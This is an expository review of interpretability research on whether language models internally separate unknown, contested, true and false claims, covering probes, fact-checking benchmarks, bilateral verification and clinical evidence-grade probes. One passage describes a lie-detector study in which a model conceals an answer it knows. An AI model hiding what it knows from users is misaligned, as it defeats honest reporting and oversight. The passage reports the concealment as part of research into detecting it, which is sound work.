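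The results for real drugs support the same conclusion. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters are unlikely to have learned what every drug in a pharmaceutical database treats, so a detector of missing knowledge should have put some of these claims in the third class. sAwMIL put at most 2 percent of them there. When it misclassified a claim about a real drug, it usually labeled a true claim false or a false claim true.

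The training labels explain much of this. Every claim about a real drug was labeled "true" or "false", whatever the model knew, and every "neither" claim contained invented names. The probe could therefore identify the "neither" claims just by telling real names from invented ones. If it also detected gaps in the model's knowledge about real drugs, it may have responded by abstaining, which it did on 6 to 35 percent of the claims about them.

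One can also dispute whether the invented claims are neither true nor false. If there is no city called Staakess, then "Staakess is located in Soldovadago" is arguably false and its negation true. About half of the invented claims are negated, so a two-way probe that split them evenly might be classifying them this way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead put a statement in the third class if neither it nor its negation has enough support in what the model has learned. Enough support means a probability above one half, so a contested claim could also meet the definition, although their data contain none.

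They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, and concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. The method could produce this result even if truth and falsehood were encoded symmetrically. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 1). The first coordinate is a single scale from false to true, and the second marks what is unknown. sAwMIL uses a type of classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between classes. In this example, such a classifier would separate "true" from the rest along (1, −1) and "false" from the rest along (−1, −1). These directions are perpendicular rather than opposite because each classifier also has to exclude the unknown claims. The finding is compatible with one scale from false to true and a separate one for lack of knowledge.

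This work does not test whether models use the third signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models along the "true" direction, which changed the probability of correct completions more than that of random ones, but they report no steering along the "neither" direction in either version of the paper.

### How invented names and fiction move the boundary

Fiction can make a claim more familiar without making it true of the real world. Language models have been trained on a lot of text about Bikini Bottom, the underwater home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, and none about Staakess. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of claim in the same 16 models.

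They first trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled the invented claims as true, retrained the probe, and counted the factually true statements that the first probe had accepted but the second rejected. They repeated this with claims from well-known fiction and with random vectors with the same statistical distribution as the hidden states. The model stayed the same throughout, so these flips measure how far the probe's boundary moved, not a change in what the model believed.

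In a second experiment, the model was given a prompt containing 100 invented or fictional claims and had to classify a factually true statement as true, false or neither. The table gives the flips as a share of all the true statements tested.

| Method and added material | Cities | Drugs | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, invented claims | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Probe, familiar fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
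| Probe, random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Prompt, invented claims | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Prompt, familiar fiction | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

Invented claims caused more flips than fiction in all six comparisons. The effect was largest for definitions, where the retrained probe rejected 47 percent of the truths that the original had accepted. Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. By their measure of distance between hidden states, invented claims lie close to factual ones, while fiction forms a distinct cluster. A probe that has to treat invented claims as true therefore needs a boundary that passes through a region also containing real facts.

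This fits with sAwMIL's success in separating invented claims from real ones. Dies and colleagues compared the distributions of activations one dimension at a time, and two groups can look similar on each dimension but still be separable when many dimensions are combined.

The number of statements may account for part of the effect. There were 3,500 invented definitions but only 2,448 fictional and 2,469 true ones, so relabelling the invented ones as true more than doubled the "true" class. The comparison is fairest for the drug data, which had 1,000 invented and 804 fictional claims, and the invented claims still caused about seven times as many flips as the fictional ones. For cities, invented claims caused barely more flips than the random vectors did.

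The prompting results are weaker evidence about familiarity. Fiction caused nearly as many flips as invented claims, and the comparison prompt contained no added text, so much of the change could come from reading 100 odd statements of any kind. A prompt with 100 ordinary facts would have shown how much of the change came from this.

Familiarity and the amount of evidence both tend to grow with the amount of text a model was trained on about a subject, but a model can be very familiar with a subject and still have no evidence on a particular question about it. The fictional statements also differ from the others in style, and Dies and colleagues found that their letter patterns differed too.

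### Signals of knowing the answer

Questions about real things avoid the problem of invented names. Researchers can ask a model the same question several times, check whether its answers are correct, and train a probe to predict correctness from the hidden state just before the answer begins.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports a probe that separated questions the model knew from those it got wrong in all eight attempts. The area under the curve (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. The best layers were 50 to 70 percent of the way through each network.

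Question length and popularity did not explain the result. Alone, length scored at most 0.58 and popularity at most 0.60. For the largest model, the probe still scored 0.831 after the questions were matched for length. A control at layer 0 scored about 0.5, but this does little to rule out wording as an explanation, because the last position contains no information about the rest of the question before any attention. A classifier trained on the full text of the questions would be a more demanding comparison.

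The scores fell as the models grew, and *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* suggests that a larger model's knowledge may be harder to read from a single hidden state. This trend is tentative because it comes from only three models in two families. The probe also compared only the two extremes and left out questions the model sometimes got right, which a signal for the amount of evidence should place in between.

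Failing eight times out of eight is also an imperfect sign of ignorance. A model that gives eight different wrong answers probably has little relevant information, but one that gives the same wrong answer eight times may have learned a popular misconception from thousands of documents. A probe trained on correctness puts both cases in one class, even though, in the terms used here, the correct answer is unknown to the first model and refuted for the second.

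*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes. This objection applies only to probes that read the hidden state after the model has answered. The paper also reports that rough automatic labels for correctness can create a false signal that persists when the probe is tested on other data, which might also affect probes that read the state before the answer.

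In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the model judged a proposed final position for an ant moving around a grid, a task chosen so that the position alone gave no clue to whether it was right. When the path was too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the hidden-state probe scored 0.58 and a measure taken from the model's output scored 0.54, both near chance. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, they scored 0.70 and 0.59.

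Here lack of knowledge appears as a weak truth signal, which can be explained without a separate signal of ignorance. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar pattern with a method borrowed from forensic testing, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method gives a model a question with candidate answers and uses its internal states to identify the answer it recognises as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 70 to 87 percent on questions the models knew and 28 to 40 percent on questions they did not know, where chance is 25 percent.

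Recognition stayed high when a model concealed an answer it knew, but fell to the level of an unknown question after Dingeto used unlearning to train that knowledge out of the model. The question stayed the same, so neither its wording nor an unfamiliar name can explain the fall. This is good evidence that hidden states reflect whether the model has the answer. But recognition measures which candidate the model favours, so a low score could mean either that the model has no evidence or that its evidence is divided among the candidates.

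### Answerable questions and the decision to answer

A model may represent that a question has no answer and still answer it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, does this often. The SelfAware dataset contains 2,338 answerable questions, drawn from existing question-and-answer collections, and 1,031 unanswerable ones, including predictions, hypotheticals and matters of opinion. A linear probe halfway through the network separates the two kinds with 97.4 percent balanced accuracy. Yet the model declines about 24 percent of the unanswerable questions and about 27 percent of the answerable ones, so its refusals seem almost unrelated to the distinction the probe detects.

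The unanswerable questions the model answers even lie slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end, on average, than those it declines. The exact refusal rates are uncertain, because a small language model sorted the replies and a person checked only 15 of them. Still, the gap is wide enough that whether this model refuses or answers is a poor guide to what it represents.

However, the probe's high accuracy does not show that the model assesses its evidence, because the probe could be detecting how the question is worded. Questions about the future or about taste tend to be worded differently from trivia questions. "Unanswerable" also covers both unknown matters, such as the result of a coin toss next year, and matters of opinion that may be contested. If the model uses the signal to decide whether to answer, steering the model towards "unanswerable" should produce more refusals.

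### Separating familiarity from evidence

Adding evidence about an invented name would help these experiments separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from that of a lack of evidence. A prompt could contain zero, one or eight independent reports that Staakess is in Soldovadago, with enough irrelevant sentences about Staakess to keep the number of mentions constant. A signal should change with the number of reports if it tracks evidence, but not if it depends only on the name.

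The second uses a famous name in a claim without evidence. Training data contains a great deal about Julius Caesar, but presumably nothing about whether his left foot was longer than his right. If the third class represents missing evidence, the probe should put a claim about Caesar's feet there, along with the claims about Staakess. If the class represents unfamiliar names, the probe should classify the claim as true or false, as it did for almost all the real drugs on which it did not abstain.

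## Contested claims: what happens when sources disagree

A model has no evidence about where Staakess is. Its training data probably includes a great deal about whether aspirin is safe for the heart, but that evidence is mixed, because low doses protect some people and put others at risk of bleeding. If a model gives a claim on each topic a probability near one half, its answers or hidden states may still differ between the two.

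### Mixed evidence in a prompt

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how evidence in a prompt affects the confidence of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They took questions with supporting passages, altered the passages in several ways, and asked the models to answer and state their confidence. The "conflicting" passages reverse every sentence, so all the evidence opposes the right answer. Only the "contradictory" passages, which keep the original and add reversed versions of half its sentences, contain evidence on both sides. The table shows the results for science questions.

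| Passage | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Original plus reversed half | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Half of the original | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Every sentence reversed | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
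| Right answer from a guess or vague memory | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Adding opposition barely changed the models' confidence, even though an original passage of six sentences would become (6, 3), which is contested under the three-to-one rule. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models filter out the false sentences. That is plausible for science questions, where a model may have learned the relevant facts in training. On maths problems, GPT-3.5 got only 8 percent right without a passage, so it had less knowledge to filter with. Compared with the original passages, the mixed ones lowered its accuracy on these problems from 95 to 78 percent, but its stated confidence only from 99.8 to 94.9 percent.

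In both models, a passage from another question lowered confidence more than a fully reversed passage did, although it adds nothing to s or r and so should have left confidence unchanged. Low stated confidence therefore doesn't show whether the relevant evidence is missing or opposed. High confidence is ambiguous too, because it refers to whatever answer the model gave. With every sentence reversed, GPT-3.5's confidence on the maths problems rose from 74 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent.

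The last row of the table is more encouraging. Passages that based the right answer on a guess or a vague memory raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points but slightly lowered its stated confidence, as if the model used the answer without treating the passage as good evidence. Kim and colleagues, however, report no significant difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence, and confidence rose slightly when they measured it from token probabilities or repeated sampling.

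They also compared pairs of passages that both contained the right answer but differed in quality, for example a reputable source and an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment and a witness's observation. The better passage led to higher stated confidence, though not always higher accuracy. Stated confidence therefore depends on the quality of evidence, but these results don't indicate that it reflects whether the evidence is contested.

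### No evidence and evidence both ways

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Assertion and Belief*, a study of Moore's paradox. The paradox is that a remark like "It's raining, but I don't believe it" can be true, yet sounds absurd when someone sincerely asserts it. The study described a speaker, Robin, in 12 situations. For each situation, models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things about a subject such as a gate.

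In one situation, Robin has no evidence about the gate. In another, the gate looked closed from one side but not from the other. The table gives each statement's average share of the ratings across nine of the twelve models, with reasoning switched on.

| Robin's evidence | "It is closed" | "It isn't closed" | "I don't know" | "It is closed, but I don't believe that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4% | 88% | 2% |
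| Both ways | 9% | 5% | 81% | 4% |

All nine models gave "I don't know" a smaller share when the evidence went both ways, but the difference was only 1 to 14 percentage points. When the models instead rated how likely each situation was after Robin said "I don't know", they gave the two situations shares that were never more than 3 points apart.

This is weak evidence that models confuse the two cases, because Robin could not say that the signs were mixed. Without that option, "I don't know" is a sensible choice in both cases. Both descriptions also state that Robin has no view, which alone may explain the answer. Zheng and colleagues found that most models chose Robin's words according to what Robin believed, even when the evidence pointed the other way. One look from each side also gives only (1, 1), which counts as unknown under the threshold rule. A better test would use eight looks from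 each side and include a statement such as "it looks closed from some angles and open from others".

### Conflict labels in fact-checking

Fact-checking benchmarks do have separate labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from fact-checking organisations, uses four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Automated systems do very badly on the last one. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), every model had an F1 score below 0.18 on it. F1 combines the share of conflicting claims a system finds with the share of its "conflicting" verdicts that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

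*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that no system in the second public competition on AVeriTeC scored above 0.1 on the conflicting or not-enough-evidence labels. Poor searching does not fully explain this, because the dataset's baseline almost never identified conflicting claims correctly even when it received the evidence human annotators had collected.

Fact-checking systems often err towards "refuted". SANCTUARY chose "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, partly because refuted claims were common in its training data and partly because incomplete search results often look contradictory. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* sampled errors on ClimateFEVER, a dataset of climate claims, and found that in about 30 percent of them, systems confused "not enough information" with "refuted", in either direction.

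The "conflicting" label is a poor guide to contested claims because it covers both claims with contradictory evidence and cherry-picked claims, which rely on selected facts and leave out others that matter. In one example, the annotators gave this label to a claim that a company had lobbied against safety regulation, but the evidence contained only one side, so a model that answered "refuted" was counted as wrong.

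Human agreement on the label is also unknown. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) notes that AVeriTeC's annotators had an overall agreement of 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that the dataset's creators did not report agreement for each label. Most claims are labelled supported or refuted, so overall agreement could be this high even if annotators often disagreed about the conflicting ones.

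*Cherry-pick Override* also reports that language models acting as judges underuse both non-committal labels, even when their instructions allow those labels, possibly because accuracy scoring gives a lucky guess as much credit as a correct "conflicting" label. A model could represent a claim as contested and still pick a side, so low scores on the "conflicting" label do not show that its hidden states lack the distinction.

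A program can separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence for the model. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a language model records whether each passage supports or opposes the claim, with a confidence for each, then gives an overall verdict. If passages point in opposite directions, the program accepts only the verdict "conflicting evidence". It replaces any verdict that breaks its rules with "not enough information". This is cautious, but a claim with evidence on both sides can end up labeled "not enough information", as under Yager's rule.

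### Asking for verification and refutation separately

A single question about truth may push a model to take a side. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model in one prompt whether it can verify an answer and in a separate prompt whether it can refute it. The model responds to each prompt three times, and they take the majority response. This method, called bilateral evaluation, has four possible results, which match Belnap's values: verified only, refuted only, both and neither.

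Allen and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 answers to graduate-level science questions and 400 answers to short factual questions. Half the answers in each set were wrong. In the paper's summary table, the three larger models gave these results:

| Questions | Verified only | Refuted only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 21.1% | 37.8% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| Short factual | 22.8% | 35.7% | 31.0% | 10.6% |

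The three smaller models also answered "both" about 30 percent of the time and "neither" about 20 percent. These figures are uncertain because averages of the paper's model-by-model results differ from its summary by up to 13 percentage points. "Both" is more common than "neither" in the averages and in the summary.

The results depend heavily on the prompt, so "both" may not mean that a claim is contested, and "neither" may not mean that it is unknown. The next table shows the three larger models' results on the short factual questions, first with a direct request and then with instructions to reason through the answer.

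| Model and prompt | Verified only | Refuted only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 46.2% | 27.8% | 5.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 10.5% | 33.5% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 21.8% | 28.5% | 5.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 15.2% | 46.2% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, direct | 58.8% | 18.0% | 8.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, reasoning | 35.0% | 17.8% | 43.8% | 3.2% |

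Reasoning prompts raised GPT-4o's rate of "both" from 6 to 56 percent and eliminated "neither". The model's training was the same each time, so the change must come from the prompts. A model that has to argue first for an answer and then against it will probably generate some support for each side. The results by subject also support this explanation. With the reasoning prompts, "both" was most common for questions about video games (64 percent) and least common for history (36 percent), although history surely has more genuine disputes.

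Models can classify contested claims as "neither" verified nor refuted. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. In another example, a model neither verified nor refuted the claim that America was discovered in 1492, on the grounds that people had reached the Americas earlier but the date is right from a European perspective. Allen and colleagues interpret this as incomplete knowledge, but the model's answer included relevant facts on both sides.

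The word "verify" is ambiguous. If it means finding some support, a claim at (8, 8) can be both verified and refuted. If it means settling the matter, the strong evidence on both sides prevents either outcome, so the claim gets "neither", the same answer as a claim at (0, 0). Asking how much evidence there is on each side would avoid the ambiguity.

The method is still useful for deciding when to trust a model. When Allen and colleagues kept only answers that the model had either verified or refuted, but not both, its average F1 score was 0.06 higher than with a single true-or-false question, but the share of answers with a definite verdict was 46 percentage points lower. "Both" and "neither" together mark unreliable verdicts, but they do not reliably separate contested claims from unknown ones.

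### Reading word lists inside a model

Behaviour may hide a distinction that the hidden states contain. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* tests this in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using the Jacobian lens. Anthropic researchers introduced this tool in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a hidden state in an intermediate layer disposes the model to produce:

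token scores = U × J × h

Here h is the hidden state and U is the model's own final step, which converts hidden states into token scores. J, the Jacobian, is a table of numbers that estimates how a small change at that layer would change the last layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The experiment needs no trained probe, so the lens cannot pick up quirks of the test sentences as a probe can.

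The researchers added up the probabilities of the words in three lists:

- support, such as "true", "correct" and "confirmed"
- refutation, such as "false", "wrong" and "myth"
- hedging, such as "maybe", "disputed" and "unknown"

They left out "yes", "no" and "not", which have too many other uses. They took the readings just before the last token of each prompt. They analysed layers 22 to 30 because readings from the layers just before layer 22 were unstable.

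The first experiment used three kinds of prompt, with 20 examples of each. In the conflict prompts, an authoritative source asserted a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended "Therefore, the claim that ... is". In the belief prompts, a user stated a common myth and the prompt ended "Based on my belief, the answer to whether ... is". The third kind began a plain factual statement, such as "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is".

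At layer 26, refutation words were typically about 50,000 times as probable in the conflict prompts as in the plain facts. Their probability then fell towards the output, as if the model had computed a judgement and then suppressed it. In the belief prompts, hedging words were more probable than refutation words in all 20 examples, which suggested lasting uncertainty about the myths.

### How matched templates changed the findings

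The three kinds of prompt also differed in grammar. "The claim that ... is" is normally followed by a word such as "true" or "false", while "the currency ... is" is followed by the name of a currency. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that kept each sentence frame and changed the evidence.

In the new version of the conflict prompts, the weaker source confirmed the fact instead of denying it. Refutation words were still roughly 250 to 3,000 times as probable as in the plain facts, even though the sources agreed. Conflict between the sources made these words only about ten times more probable again, and that increase was marginally significant. In the belief prompts, true beliefs produced as much hedging as myths, so the hedging came from the phrase "the answer to whether". When the model continued the conflict prompts for 12 tokens, it stated an explicit verdict in 17 of 20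 cases, so it had not suppressed one.

One measure survived, the balance score:

B = log₁₀(probability of refutation words) − log₁₀(probability of support words)

If a sentence frame makes all judgement words more probable by the same factor, that factor cancels. A score of 1.5 means refutation words are about 30 times as probable as support words. In most layers, B averaged between 1.3 and 1.7 when the sources disagreed, and about −1.6 when they agreed. The sign of B was correct for 18 of the 20 conflict prompts and 17 of the 20 agreement prompts.

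B also tended to be higher for myths than for true beliefs, with a ratio of refutation to support words 4 to 10 times as high. No source in those prompts indicated whether the belief was true, so the score reflects knowledge from training as well as evidence in the prompt.

### Why the balance score does not identify a contested state

The balance score measures direction. Like the CCS reading, it does not show whether both sides are strong or both are weak. It is zero when support and refutation words each have a probability of 10 percent, and also when each has a probability of 0.001 percent. The raw probabilities keep this difference, so they are worth recording separately, but the matched templates showed that grammar strongly affects them.

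The raw probabilities also look more like those of a refuted claim than a contested one. In several layers, the ratio of refutation to support words was about a thousand times higher for the conflict prompts than for the agreement prompts. Refutation words were only about ten times as probable, so support words must have been roughly a hundred times less probable. If the model had represented strong evidence on both sides, support words should have stayed probable while refutation words became more probable.

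A reading of "refuted" is also wrong for this evidence, because the more authoritative source asserted the claim and the claim was true. The model still often called it false. The researchers conclude that the model gives too much weight to the last source. They may be right, but the denial always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from that of denial. A rule that checked only whether the last source confirmed or denied the claim would have classified all 40 prompts correctly. B may therefore be tracking the wording of the last source's statement more than the balance of the evidence.

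The design also leaves the amount of evidence untested. Every prompt has two sources, so the total is the same for conflict (1, 1) and agreement (2, 0). There is no prompt with the same ending in which nobody has investigated the claim. Even with such a prompt, the hedging list could not be used to distinguish uninvestigated claims from disputed ones, because it groups "unknown" with "disputed" and "debated".

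Small changes would make this a real test. The researchers could split the hedging list, put the denial first in half the prompts, and compare prompts with no sources, one on each side and eight on each side, adding irrelevant sentences to equalise the length. If the model represents a claim as contested, words such as "disputed" should be more probable with eight sources on each side than with none, in either order. Even a positive result would show only a correlation, because the study did not edit any hidden states. The lens can also detect only what the model could put into words.

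### Conflict between the prompt and memory

Most research on conflict inside language models is about prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, rather than sources that disagree with each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists conflict between prompt and training as one of three kinds of knowledge conflict, along with contradictions between parts of a prompt and contradictions within the model's memory.

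To create a conflict between prompt and memory, researchers usually ask a model a question without any context, then ask it again with text that contradicts its first answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write computer code, sorts the new responses into those that follow memory, those that follow the prompt and all others. It has no separate category for responses that point out the disagreement.

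Researchers have looked for attention heads that favour either information in the prompt or information the model learned in training. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, Yu and colleagues found heads of both kinds. Li and colleagues later found that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so changing a single head may not reliably steer the model towards either source.

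*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that experiments with contradictory prompts confound where an answer came from with how the model resolved the conflict. A probe that predicts that the model will follow the prompt may detect only which answer the model favors, which is a matter of direction, even if the model keeps no record that the sources disagreed.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) studies disagreement between sources directly. As the model reasons, a probe classifies the hidden state at each token as one of three kinds of conflict or as no conflict. Conflict is rare in long chains of reasoning, so the training gives conflict tokens extra weight to stop the probe from always predicting "no conflict". The "no conflict" class is too broad for the present question, though, because it includes both tokens where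 the sources agree and tokens where the model has no relevant information.

Conflict within memory is closer to a contested claim, since training data on a disputed subject supports more than one answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes measuring this conflict by semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. Semantic entropy is also high when a model has no information about the answer and produces a different guess each time, so the measure alone cannot distinguish contested claims from unknown ones.

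The same work found that models were harder to persuade with new context about facts that change over time or are open to dispute. Whether a fact belonged to this group predicted resistance better than its popularity did. This is consistent with a long record of mixed evidence making each new report count for less. However, the group also includes facts that merely change over time, so dispute may not be the cause.

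Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where conflicting memories interact inside a model. In four models, conflicts about both invented and real subjects often arose and were resolved in the final layers. They found no attention heads that resolve conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing pieces of knowledge. If so, a model could hold support for both answers until late in its processing, and a probe that reads only the final layers might detect only the answer that prevailed. Their interventions were much less effective on real subjects than on invented ones, so the evidence for this account is weakest for the kind of claim people actually dispute.

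## Reading the strength of evidence from hidden states

Medical bodies grade the evidence for a claim separately from the claim itself. Several large trials that favour a treatment are much better grounds for using it than one small trial with the same result. Researchers can use published grades as labels for a probe without counting the evidence themselves.

### A probe for clinical evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The dataset contained 45,134 medical claims, of which 20,611 had an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. For each model, the study trained a linear probe to predict the grade from the hidden state at the claim's last token. On 3,093 held-out claims, the median AUROC (area under the ROC curve, scaled so that 50 is chance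 and 100 is perfect) was 71.8, compared with 44.8 when the grades were shuffled.

The probes' median accuracy was about 47 percent, but the models did much worse when Tayebi Arasteh asked them to state the grade. Among the 16 models that gave usable replies without examples, median accuracy was 22.2 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Giving the models eight worked examples did not help. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that does not appear in their answers.

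The difference in accuracy overstates the probes' advantage over the models' stated grades. About 48.5 percent of the test claims have the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would be more accurate than the median probe. The probes could learn how common each grade was from 14,425 labelled examples, whereas the models saw at most two examples of each grade. Rank correlations avoid most of this problem. The median correlation with the correct grade was 0.342 for the probes and −0.034 for the grades the models stated when given no examples, so the probes' predictions contained information about the grade that the replies lacked.

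It is less clear that this information concerns evidence. The table shows where the graded claims came from.

| Grade | Trialstreamer | Medical reversals | Community Guide | Preventive Services Task Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 395 | 106 | 12 |
| Moderate | 4,970 | 0 | 68 | 35 |
| Low | 9,945 | 0 | 50 | 7 |
| Very low | 4,955 | 0 | 0 | 68 |

Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials, supplied 96 percent of the claims. Each of its claims reports a finding from one trial. Software estimates the trial's risk of bias, and the claim's grade depends on how the trial ranks on that estimate within the collection. The best quarter get "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low". One claim, for example, compares the roughness of polished and glazed surfaces. Such a sentence doesn't indicate how well the researchers ran the trial, so a model that could not grade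 it may have lacked the necessary information.

These grades also have little to do with the amount of evidence, because each is based on one trial and only the trial's estimated quality varies. The task force's grades have a different problem, because the study puts services that the task force recommends against in the same "very low" category as services with insufficient evidence. The study describes the services recommended against as "settled false", so a single grade covers both refuted and unknown claims.

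### How much of the signal was wording

A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short letter sequences reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe in any of the 22 models. Combining its scores with the hidden states lowered the AUROC by 5.6 points on average. This drop does not prove that the hidden states contained no additional information, because a probe with thousands of extra inputs can overfit. But Tayebi Arasteh also found that the word classifier was better than the probe at ranking pairs of claims with different grades, whether the two claims had similar or dissimilar wording.

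After controlling for the word classifier's scores, the probe's readings correlated only 0.114 with the correct grades. The paper describes this as not significant in any model, although a correlation of that size across 3,093 claims would normally be significant. The readings may therefore reflect some information beyond wording, or aspects of wording that the word classifier missed.

The probe scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier based on claim length, hedging words and word frequency, so it was measuring more than these surface features. Within a single source, where differences in house style cannot help, it still scored 59.9, which is above chance but well below the headline figure.

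In the Qwen3 family, AUROC fell from 75.7 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 70.4 in the model with 14 billion. If the models were judging evidence, one would expect AUROC to rise with size. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models' hidden states stay closer to the surface wording, which a linear probe can read directly.

The probes also failed to transfer between grading systems. When they were trained on two systems and tested on claims from the third, AUROC was 52.0, compared with 53.1 for shuffled labels. Some loss was inevitable because the systems do not measure the same thing, but a probe that detected evidence strength in general should still have done better than chance.

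In the last control, a steering experiment, Tayebi Arasteh added the grade direction to the hidden states of six models and measured how certain their answers sounded. This raised certainty more than adding a random direction did in only three of the six, and the average difference was not significant. The experiment gives no evidence that the models use the information the probe detects.

### Grade, truth and the source of a claim

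One result does look like a separation of belief direction from strength of evidence. The grade direction and the truth direction were at 90.0 degrees to each other, and the grade direction predicted whether claims were true no better than chance (AUROC 50.4).

In the full collection, grade and truth are correlated, so Tayebi Arasteh built a balanced set for this test. It had 4,000 low-grade claims and 234 high-grade ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. The truth direction was a difference of means.

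On the balanced set, a probe told high grades from low ones with an AUROC of 99.9. That is suspiciously high for a property that was hard to read in the full collection, though Tayebi Arasteh takes it as a sign that the separation from truth is genuine. The sources of the claims explain the high score. At least 3,993 of the 4,000 low-grade claims come from Evidence Inference, a set of short statements about trial results, such as that vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo. Evidence Inference has no evidence grades, so the study assigned "low" to these statements by rule. None of the high-grade claims come from it; they are recommendations from two expert panels and summaries of medical reversals, which are established practices that a later trial overturned.

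A probe can therefore identify the grade by recognising the source. Its "grade direction" may separate trial results from public health recommendations, and there is no reason to expect this distinction to predict truth.

The truth labels are also doubtful. The reversals are supposed to be false claims with strong evidence behind them, but one example, about lockable boxes for storing pesticides in Sri Lanka, describes the trial and reports that the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning. It is labelled "false" because the old practice failed, even though the text reports the later finding. The text also calls this result a "reversal", a word that should not appear in a probe's input in this kind of test.

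The truth direction itself was weak, with probes for truth reaching a median AUROC of only 58.5 among the low-grade claims, where source and style were nearly constant. A direction fitted to a weak signal is partly noise, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to any other.

### Why a right angle proves little

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Take one vector as the first axis of a space with d dimensions and pick the other at random, with length 1. The cosine is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average square of 1/d, and

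typical size of the cosine = 1/√d

The root-mean-square cosine between two random directions is 0.58 in three dimensions, so a near-perfect right angle would be noteworthy there. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 0.02 for a model whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions. About 95 percent of random pairs in that space are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

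Hidden states vary much more along some dimensions than others, so the angle between directions fitted to real data can differ from 90 degrees by more than this. Refitting the directions many times with shuffled labels would show by how much. The angle found with the real labels is informative only if it differs from the angles found with shuffled ones.

In the clinical study's full collection, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2, even though the angle between the grade and truth directions was 89.3 degrees. Perpendicular directions can give closely related readings, just as height and weight can be correlated when plotted on perpendicular axes, because the correlation depends on where the data lie.

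Two directions can also carry separate information when they are far from perpendicular. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the readings along them together determine both coordinates. The angle also depends on the scale of each coordinate. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart, even though the rescaling doesn't change the information.

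The four tests for separateness are more informative than the angle between two directions. The clinical study's balanced set was a reasonable way to hold truth fixed, but the source still varied with the evidence grade.

### Whether evidence bears on the question

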